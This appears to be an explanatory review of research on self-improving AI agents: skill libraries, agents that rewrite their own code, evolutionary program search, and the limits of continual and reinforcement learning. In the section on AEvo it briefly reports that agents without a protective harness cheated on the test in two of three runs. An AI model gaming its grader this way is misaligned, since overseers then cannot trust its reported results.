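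Their experiment used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They used 50 tasks for learning, 14 for checking new skills and 25 for a final test. The agent, which ran on a model called Hy3, attempted every learning task three times in each of five rounds. Its prompt included every skill in the active library. With only three general skills written by people, it succeeded 46% of the time.

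| Round | Skills, no checks | Success, no checks | Skills, with checks | Success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without checks, the agent lost most of its gains. The version with checks kept improving and finished 10 points above the unchecked version's best round, with about a fifth as many skills.

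### What the checks involve

A new skill has to pass four checks before the agent can use it.

1. A program checks that the skill file has the required fields.
2. The agent attempts the 14 checking tasks with and without the skill. The harness rejects the skill if it lowers the success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.
4. From the skills that remain, the harness builds a set by repeatedly adding the one that most improves success on the 14 tasks. It stops when no skill helps.

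The last check catches skills that are harmless alone but conflict with each other. Without it, the agent ended with 58 skills and a success rate of 64% instead of 72%. Leaving out the trial runs in the second check lowered success to 62%. Leaving out the language model's review lowered success by 4 points, and leaving out the format check lowered it by 2, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

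In each trial run for these checks, the agent attempts a task, and an attempt used at least 770,000 tokens on average in the checked version. At that rate, testing one skill once on all 14 tasks would take more than 10 million tokens, yet Shang and colleagues say the checks take little compute and count the trial runs as needing no model calls. The checks also give the agent information from 14 extra tasks, which the unchecked version never received. Some of the checked version's advantage may come from that information and not from keeping faults out.

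Checking takes time as well. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that adopts a change early may act on incomplete evidence, but waiting to test the change more widely delays its benefits. In the second round of the experiment, the unchecked agent was slightly ahead.

### How strong the evidence for a peak is

Shang and colleagues call the fall after the third round a phase transition, when new skills start to do more harm than good. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap, but Shang and colleagues argue that the shape of the curves matters more than any single round, and that such a difference could not arise by chance with 50 tasks.

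That claim is too strong for the unchecked curve. Five results in random order would rise to a single peak and then fall about 12% of the time. The steady rise with checks is better evidence, since five random results would come out in increasing order less than 1% of the time. The fall is also more convincing than the overlapping intervals suggest, because the agent faced the same tasks in every round. With 150 attempts per round, the random variation in the difference between two rounds is at most about 6 points, and the fall was 12 points. However, measuring the fall from the highest of the five rounds exaggerates it somewhat. Each version also has only one curve, so nobody knows how much another learning run would differ.

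The paper's separate success rates for easy, medium and hard tasks also make the position of the peak uncertain. Weighted by the number of tasks, they average 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the reported totals. The peak may therefore have come at 68 skills rather than 105.

The curve also comes from the tasks the agent was learning from. The main results do not include the unchecked library's score on the 25 final test tasks, which would be the most direct test of whether the library harms performance on new tasks. The unchecked library was still useful on another benchmark. In 200 tasks that each ask for a single command, the agent scored 57.5% with the three general skills, 65.5% with the 179 unchecked skills and 69.0% with the 37 checked ones. Shang and colleagues suggest that faulty skills do less harm in short tasks.

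Finally, the number of skills may have caused more of the fall than errors did. All 179 were in the prompt at once, and even correct skills can distract the model or contradict each other. Adding 74 harmless skills to the third-round library would show how much of the fall comes from size alone.

### Whether the damage is irreversible

According to Shang and colleagues, the harm from bad skills is "structurally irreversible" once those skills enter the library. To test this, they identified eight harmful skills in the unchecked library after the fifth round and deleted them, then also deleted the skills descended from those eight.

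| Library | Success |
|---|---|
| Unchecked, round 3 | 62.3% |
| Unchecked, round 5 | 50.0% |
| Round 5 without the eight harmful skills | 51.7% |
| Round 5 without those skills or their descendants | 56.7% |

Deleting the harmful skills recovered 1.7 points of the 12.3-point fall, and deleting their descendants as well brought the total recovered to 6.7. Shang and colleagues conclude that the other 5.6 points cannot be recovered. One example supports the idea that later skills inherit errors from earlier ones. A skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git led to two more skills in the next round, for merging and rebasing. Both stayed in the library after the original was gone, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

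These differences are too small to support the argument. A gain of 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150, and 5.6 points is about eight, so either could be chance. The small gain from deleting eight skills also has a simpler explanation. The prompt still contained 171 skills, and if the library was too large or other skills in it conflicted, removing 4% of it would not help much.

The theory also doesn't account for the useful advice that can be lost when a bad skill's descendants are deleted. Under the theory, deleting the skill and its descendants always beats deleting the skill alone, provided at least one descendant has inherited the flaw. The paper defines a descendant as any skill that the model wrote with the original in its input. Since the input included the whole library, every skill counts as a descendant of every skill from earlier rounds, and a strict cleanup of one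 bad skill from the first round would delete up to 144 others.

More simply, restoring a copy of the library from the third round would bring back the state that produced 62%, because everything the agent has learned is in files. The agent would lose its later skills, but the harness could run those through the same checks and keep the good ones. Wang and colleagues make a similar point in their mathematical analysis. Deleting a skill does not remove its descendants or the records it influenced, but a later cleanup can remove the descendants, and the harness can exclude the affected records when the model writes new skills. They write that the remaining influence "need not be irreversible".

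In practice, it is hard to trace an error from one skill to the later skills it affected. Shang and colleagues observe that existing libraries do not record which skills were in the model's input when it wrote a new one. Keeping such a log would be easy, but it would help only if the agent loads a few skills at a time. Otherwise the log would list the whole library as the source of every new skill.

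### The checked skills with other models

If the checked skills contained quirks of Hy3, they should be of little use to other models. Shang and colleagues froze the 37 skills and gave them to five models on the 25 test tasks.

| Model | Three general skills | 37 checked skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 56% |
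| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36% | 52% |

All five models improved. Each gain is only two to four tasks, too small to mean much alone, but together the gains suggest that the skills contain knowledge other models can use. Hy3 gained 12 points here, compared with 26 on the tasks it had learned from, so the final score of 72% overstates how well the agent would do on new tasks.

### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

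Another way to limit copying is to store no skills at all. Wang and colleagues designed an agent that keeps only records of its attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or has the model write advice based on them. It deletes the advice after the task, so it can't reuse wrong advice on later tasks.

They tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, and averaged the results on held-out tasks after ten rounds of learning. The agent that wrote fresh advice each time succeeded in 59.9% of tasks. Agents that stored only records reached 53.5%, those that stored only lessons 49.0%, and those that stored both 49.3%.

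The most direct comparison changed only what happened to the advice after the task.

| Model and task | Advice deleted | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing advice did harm in all four cases, and far more with the weaker model. This doesn't prove that errors spread from earlier advice to later advice, because stored advice can also fail when it is too general or is retrieved for the wrong task. Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether lessons inherit errors. They marked a lesson as harmful if tasks that used it went worse than tasks that didn't, and found that lessons with a harmful ancestor were harmful more often in most settings. But the agent may have used some families of lessons on harder tasks,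 which would make those lessons look harmful, and the paper doesn't report group sizes.

Deleting the advice does not fully break the cycle, since bad advice can still shape an attempt whose record the agent keeps. It also prevents the agent from building up a set of reliable skills. Filtering lessons had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons for the agent that stored them, that agent's success rate in the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to the agent that wrote fresh advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, which suggests that lessons can pass a strong model's screening and still interfere with advice written for the task at hand.

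### Long projects that undo their own progress

In a software project, each change builds on earlier code, so mistakes can last even if the agent has no skill library. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks in early 2026 writing a compiler. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each session started with only the project's files, which included the agents' notes on progress and failed approaches. The compiler grew to 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel.

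Near the end, the agents began to break working parts of the compiler whenever they added new ones. Carlini added automated tests on every change and stricter rules against breaking existing code. These helped the agents check their work, but new features and fixes still frequently broke what already worked, and Carlini could not fully remove several of the compiler's limitations. If each change adds one working feature and breaks r others on average, the number of working features stops growing when r reaches 1, no matter how many changes the agents make.

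This happened at different levels for different models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 got as far as Linux before its progress slowed.

Larger studies have found the same kind of decline. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which the share of tests that passed fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code through 98 stages of development. In *SWE-CI* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues gave 20 models 100 maintenance tasks from real Python projects. Agents had up to 20 rounds per task to bring an old version of a program up to the standard of one that was, on average, 233 days newer.

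Chen and colleagues found that most models finished fewer than a quarter of their tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. By the chain formula, the underlying difference in risk per round is small. Over 20 rounds, a 25% chance of breaking nothing corresponds to a 6.7% risk per round, and a 50% chance to a 3.4% risk. Breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. For 11 of the 20, not necessarily the same ones, each breakage tended to affect fewer tests in later rounds.

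Within every company's range, each newer model scored higher for maintaining code over time, and models from 2026 improved the most. The study dates from March 2026, so it does not cover the latest models. Suiche's *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* describes a project built with some of these. Claude Fable 5 wrote a basic operating-system kernel, modelled on that of Windows, in 38 minutes of active work. Over the next eight days, mostly with Opus 4.8, the project grew until it could load real Windows drivers and run real Windows programs. This is one developer's project, with no count of how often changes broke earlier work, so it shows that newer models can build faster and further but not how much less damage they do to existing code.

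## Agents that search over programs or rewrite their own code

Some systems use a frozen model to rewrite programs and keep the versions that score well. Unlike a skill library, which leaves the agent's human-written control code unchanged, this kind of search sometimes rewrites the agent's own harness. If the harness limits the agent's performance, rewriting it should raise the level at which the agent plateaus.

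### The search loop

Most of these systems repeat four steps.

1. The harness picks one or more programs from an archive of earlier attempts.
2. The model reads them, usually with their scores and error messages, and writes a changed version.
3. A grader runs the new program and scores it.
4. The harness adds the program and its score to the archive.

The archive also keeps programs that are not the best so far, because a change that lowers the score now may make a later improvement possible.

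AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for programs that solve a given problem, such as code that packs circles into a square, and leaves the agent itself unchanged. Other systems search for a better harness, which the agent then uses on later tasks. A few also let the model rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. Zhou and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it lasts beyond the current solution and alters how the agent solves later tasks, so a better circle packing does not qualify.

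The best score so far can never fall, and it rises even if the system learns nothing. Suppose every proposal is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The nth proposal is then a new best with probability 1/n, so the expected number of new bests is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5 in 100 proposals and 6 in 200. The best score therefore rises less and less often, with an occasional late jump. To show that a search builds on its own results, researchers need other evidence, such as gains over plain sampling with the same model and budget, improvements that carry over to new domains, or progress that continues through a much longer run.

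### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each change on a benchmark instead. The system started with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the harness chose a parent from the archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and built it into its own code. This produced a new agent, which joined the archive if it could still edit code.

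Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes. It also attempted the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while o3-mini attempted those from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The original agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the success rate climbed from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was about a third smaller than on the sample, probably because some of the agents that scored best on the 50 tasks were lucky.

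The improvements were sensible engineering changes that let the final agents edit part of a file, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. Some of the gains carried over between benchmarks. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the agent from the Polyglot run gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress tapered off after early gains. When each new agent replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive helped the full system avoid this problem, and two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

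The agents could not change some parts of the search, including the rule for choosing parents. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. They expect the frozen model to limit the result. Later systems have also changed the search rule. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants.

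### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an overlap between the tasks its agents solve and the task of improving an agent, since both are coding tasks. Getting better at reviewing papers, however, does not by itself make an agent better at rewriting its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a single program that contains both the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies the agent, and the agent can edit both.

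They tested this on two tasks in the same runs: predicting whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper, and writing reward functions, which tell a simulated four-legged robot what to learn. For the robot task, the agents practised with walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations.

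| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improving part frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences between systems. The initial agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format, although the model could judge papers. Notes that one agent kept during a run imply that about half of the papers had been accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. Against that baseline, the full system improved from roughly 0.5 to 0.71, while a reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.63. The versions with a median of zero mostly failed to fix the format, which is a real failure of self-improvement, though a person could have fixed it in a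 few minutes. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either job.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine when both used the same models and number of iterations. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. Being able to edit the improvement procedure brought no visible advantage here, where the old procedure already suited the task.

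A transfer test provides stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the first two jobs, froze the improving part, and had the agents build a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the score had risen by 0.630 when both parts carried over, 0.620 with only the improving part, 0.100 with only the task-solving part, and zero with neither. The improving part had acquired general practices, such as recording scores across generations and keeping notes on failed changes. In one note, the agent recorded that the previous change had overcorrected, so that the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers.

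The initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so part of this gain was again a formatting repair. A longer experiment suggests that the transferred habits saved time without raising the limit. After 200 iterations in which every part could change, agents with transferred habits scored 0.640 and agents that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The models, the tasks, the scoring and the main rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

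### Sharing discoveries between agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool that appears in one branch of the family tree reaches other branches only if another agent reinvents it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two parents at a time and shows each the code changes and failure logs of both. It chooses parents by score × √novelty, where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its nearest neighbours solve.

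The system with a shared search rose from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps branches separate, reached 56.7% after producing the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the final scores were 88.3% for the shared search and 68.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best agent from the shared search combined eight of the nine useful tools that had appeared during the runs, compared with five for the best agent from separate branches. A run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000.

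The rise to 71.0% does not measure self-improvement alone, because the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of each run. The comparison between the two methods is fairer, since both switched models at the same point, but their SWE-bench scores seem to come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks but no whole number out of the full benchmark's 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The third-best agents scored 63.3% and 48.3%, which both match whole numbers out of 60, so sharing would probably still show an advantage in a fairer comparison.

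### Leaving a plateau

A search can stall because its own rules keep producing the same kind of proposal. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AEvo, which adds a second agent. Between stretches of search, this agent reads the record of candidates, scores and failures and edits the rules for the next stretch, but it doesn't propose answers itself. When one run on abstract reasoning puzzles got stuck, the agent instructed the search to drop old feedback and sample more varied alternatives. This produced a stronger candidate, but two later edits made the results worse.

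One test task was to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. The table shows the best of three runs of up to 100 rounds each. OpenEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with a fixed search procedure.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 7,086 | 3,015 |
| OpenEvolve | 2,411 | 2,464 |
| Coding agent alone | 1,615 | 1,667 |
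| AEvo, editing a search procedure | 1,803 | not reported |
| AEvo, steering a coding agent | 1,519 | 1,138 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the curves of OpenEvolve and Hyperagents as flattening, while AEvo's jumped after plateaus. The ability to edit the procedure cannot fully explain this difference, because Hyperagents also has that ability and did worst with both models. Persistence explains part of AEvo's lead. GPT-5.4's coding agent, Codex, found its best program in round 4 when working alone, and such agents often stopped once progress became difficult. AEvo kept Codex going and found its best program in round 99.

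The timing of the best results is evidence that these searches built on earlier rounds. If every round were an independent draw, the best result would come in the last four rounds only 4% of the time. Five of the nine results in the table came that late, including both of OpenEvolve's. So OpenEvolve, whose procedure is fixed, was also still improving at the end, though slowly.

When the researchers extended AEvo's search to 200 rounds, the result improved from 1,138 cycles to 1,121, or 1.5%, a much slower rate of progress than before. The search also depends on keeping the grader out of the agents' reach. In another experiment, without the protective harness, agents in two of three runs cheated on the test and produced no valid result.

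*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler trigger, detecting a plateau when the best score has not improved for a set number of generations. A language model then lists the ideas that the top programs share, and the harness prompts the proposing model to avoid them and explore others.

The reason for avoiding successful ideas is that a search must vary them to find out which ones matter. If every program tried so far used both a clever starting position and a particular optimiser, or neither, the scores would look the same whichever of the two improved them. Chen and colleagues prove this as a theorem. If two explanations predict the same scores for every program tried, but their best programs differ by at least Δ in value, then any search limited to such programs will fall short by an average of at least Δ/2 under one of the explanations.

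ExpEvolve was tested on 11 mathematical problems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 200 evaluated programs per run. Its average score was better than that of a simple sampling method on 10 problems and equal on the other. When the same budget was divided into fewer, larger generations, it was better on eight and equal on three. In one run described in detail, 11 programs set a new best, compared with about 6 expected from independent draws. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't isolate the value of the plateau rule. The budget also counts only evaluated programs, not the extra model calls ExpEvolve makes to identify ideas.

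### Simple sampling with the same budget

If a search's gains come from its archive and selection rules, it should clearly beat methods without them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source search system, with two simple methods. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

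Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Some examples are below, with AlphaEvolve's own results for reference, though AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
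|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Points that form no small triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem and also used cheaper models in the Gemini family, so this is not a precise ranking. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, and sequential sampling beat a specialised system in six of ten machine-learning competitions.

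Changing the problem's formulation mattered more than changing the search method. For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods had improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. They conclude that current systems have "a confined form of open-endedness", because people still decide what the search can vary.

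The most worrying result for self-improving agents comes from three search methods that designed harnesses for GPT-4.1-nano to answer competition mathematics questions. All the winning harnesses did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote over several answers. The searches had tested each harness on too few questions, so they mostly selected harnesses that had been lucky. Retesting the most promising harnesses on more questions fixed much of this problem, even with independent sampling.

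*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzes 121 runs of four search systems, with 100 iterations per run. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and that share grew during nearly every run. The final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most iterations did not contribute to it.

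On the programming-contest problems, the typical run found its best program 49% of the way through. Independent draws would give about 50%, but so could quick early learning followed by a stall. On the mathematical problems, the typical run found its best program 75% of the way through, which suggests that later programs built to some extent on earlier ones.

Much of that late progress may have come from tuning the numbers in existing programs. The researchers took unfinished programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust their numbers, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best. The early iterations still had to find the program's structure, so this is evidence only that new ideas plateau late in a run.

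Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts that had led to 36 new best programs, ten times each. The reruns almost never reproduced the original program, but the typical rerun got 76% of the original's score. That figure is hard to interpret because each prompt already contained results from earlier in the run, and copying the parent program could have scored nearly as well.

Accumulating earlier results can still help. Sequential sampling, which also passes them on, beat independent sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems, lost on two and tied on three. ExpEvolve then improved on sequential sampling. But the evidence suggests that an elaborate archive is not enough to keep a search improving.

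### Changing the model inside the search

Swapping the model while keeping the harness fixed shows how much each contributes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports this test on SWE-bench for both the original harness and the one its search found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

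The three models scored within 4 points of each other with the original harness and 26.5 points apart with the evolved one. The search had removed a limit that held back all three, so the choice of model mattered much more. The best result came from a model that was not used in the search, so the changes were not specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On the processor task, changing the model made almost no difference to OpenEvolve's results, which suggests that its procedure was limiting them. With AEvo steering a coding agent, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.4 cut the cycle count by 25%. The same switch slightly lowered AEvo's score on an autocorrelation problem, so the better model depended on the task.

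ExpEvolve kept its advantage over sequential sampling when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Gemini-3.7-Flash. Better search methods and better models therefore seem to contribute to progress partly independently.

### New mathematical results

The strongest evidence against a low ceiling is that AI systems have found results that no person had found. If a search with a frozen model can do this, the model's training data does not simply cap what the search can find. These results may also show that a system can keep improving, depending on what produced them.

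AlphaEvolve's record bounds are the closest case to a search with an archive. Gideoni and colleagues examined nine of them. Independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a $20 budget matched or beat two, so reaching those two did not require building on earlier programs. Sequential sampling matched or beat two more, including the circle packing. AlphaEvolve stayed ahead on the other five, and its larger budget, expert hints or archive could be responsible. Expert advice in the prompt helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its best known circle packing in three out of three runs with the advice and one out of three without it.

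The largest gap was in the 11-dimensional ball problem, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls and both simple methods stopped at 438. A newer model may close most of that gap. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, sequential sampling with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 582 in all three runs. But with the same budget split into smaller generations, the same model and method never got past 438. The model is also recent enough that its training data may include published answers.

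For AI proofs, the source of the gain is often clearer. In August 2026, the mathematicians Lorist and Schwenninger proved Crouzeix's conjecture, which limits how large a polynomial of a matrix can be. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, they credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding a key lead, and say they developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves. This gain came from a strong model working with experts, who did at least part of the work of building on earlier findings.

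Chen and colleagues cite two results from OpenAI. In May 2026 one of its models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published results on ten open problems, with proofs in the formal language Lean. OpenAI credits the first result to a model. That fits a gain from stronger models better than a gain from a growing archive, but the model could still have run a long search that stored intermediate results. Running an older model with the same search and budget, and the newer model without stored results, would distinguish the two explanations.

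Gideoni and colleagues note that Tsoukalas and colleagues found a very simple search competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that each cost hundreds of dollars.

Search with a fixed model can go beyond human knowledge without any learning. The model needs only a small chance of success and a checker that recognises valid results. If each independent attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a valid new proof, 300,000 attempts will find at least one about 95% of the time. Search can still reach a ceiling when a problem has a best possible answer. For example, the sum of the radii of 26 circles packed into a square has a maximum, so a system could break every human record and then have nothing left to improve once it reached that maximum.

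## Whether updating or replacing the model raises the limit

A frozen model with an outside checker can find results that no person knew, but every search still draws its ideas from the same weights. Developers can lift that restriction by continuing to train the model on its agent's experience, or by replacing it with a stronger model and letting the agent keep its library.

### What training can store

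*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three places where an agent can keep what it learns. The context window, which is all the text the model can process at once, is the quickest to write to, but its contents are lost soonest. External memory, including skill files, lasts longer, but the agent has to retrieve an item before using it. Weights are the hardest to change but give the most reliable recall.

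The context window limits an agent in two ways. Even a window of a million tokens eventually fills up, and the agent then has to drop or summarise something. A summary can leave out the reason for an improvement, which can lead the agent to undo it later. Models also use information in some parts of a long input better than in others, so doubling the length does not double the usable information.

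Training avoids several of the failures that limit skill libraries. A procedure in the weights takes no room in the input, and the agent can't overlook it in a list of a thousand descriptions. Training can also improve the model's task proposals and judgements, and it can store patterns that nobody has put into words.

Hou and colleagues add that abilities in the weights carry over to new situations more easily than a skill library built for one project. But text memory has the advantage that other models can read it, as the banking experiments showed, whereas an update to one model's weights generally doesn't fit a different model.

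### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, θ. After k tasks, the aim is to keep the total loss L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_k(θ) low, but the training data may cover only the latest task. Training on that data alone does not penalise weight changes that ruin performance on earlier tasks.

Continued training can damage abilities a model already has, and Hou and colleagues survey the evidence. Luo and colleagues found that it damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension in models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and that the larger models in this range lost more. Tests on the TRACE benchmark showed that training on a series of new tasks also weakened instruction following and the effects of safety training. Zheng and colleagues found that some of the loss is only apparent, because a model may still have the knowledge but no longer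 apply it to the old task. They also found that keeping the model's lowest layers fixed largely prevents this.

Mixing old data into the new also helps. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, in models of up to 10 billion weights, a small share of the original training text and a suitable learning rate kept the damage close to negligible. Another remedy is to freeze the main model and train a small add-on for each task.

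The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy given examples, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's outputs on the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to change them less than supervised fine-tuning does.

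Suppose a model answers a new kind of question correctly in style A 20% of the time and correctly in style B 5% of the time. If it is trained to copy correct examples that are all in style B, it ends up using only style B. Reinforcement learning rewards both styles, so it tends to preserve their ratio and ends at 80% A and 20% B. Both trained models always answer correctly, but copying changes the model more. The KL divergence from the original model, which sums new probability × ln(new probability/old probability) over the possible outputs, is about 3.0 after copying and 1.4 after reinforcement learning.

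Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. The company aims to do this with a trillion-parameter model but has not yet shown one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Much recent training uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, just as an agent that never solves a task has no skill to store. So this kind of training may not be able to take a model beyond what it could already do on a lucky attempt.

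In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original models already contained all the reasoning paths the trained ones used, and that training had removed some correct paths.

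An invented example with 100 problems shows how this can happen. Before training, the model solves each of 60 problems in 30% of attempts and each of another 25 in 2% of attempts. It never solves the remaining 15. Training raises the success rate on the group of 60 to 80% but lowers it to zero on the group of 25.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
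| 1 | 18.5% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 84.9% | 60.0% |

The trained and original models perform equally well at about eight attempts. An agent that gives up after four, as Voyager did, would add more skills to its library with the trained model, but one that keeps returning to its failed tasks would eventually learn more with the original.

*ProRL* (2025) replied that reinforcement learning needs more time. After prolonged training on a wide range of problems, its model solved some that the original had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek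 models. Yue and colleagues' result therefore doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning. But the teacher supplies outside information, so the second paper's gains don't show that a model can get past its limits by practising alone.

Failing all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test doesn't prove that a problem was impossible for the original model. At the 95% confidence level, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. When answers are short, lucky guesses can cause the opposite error, making a model appear able to solve a problem that it can't. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 possible answers has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 tries.

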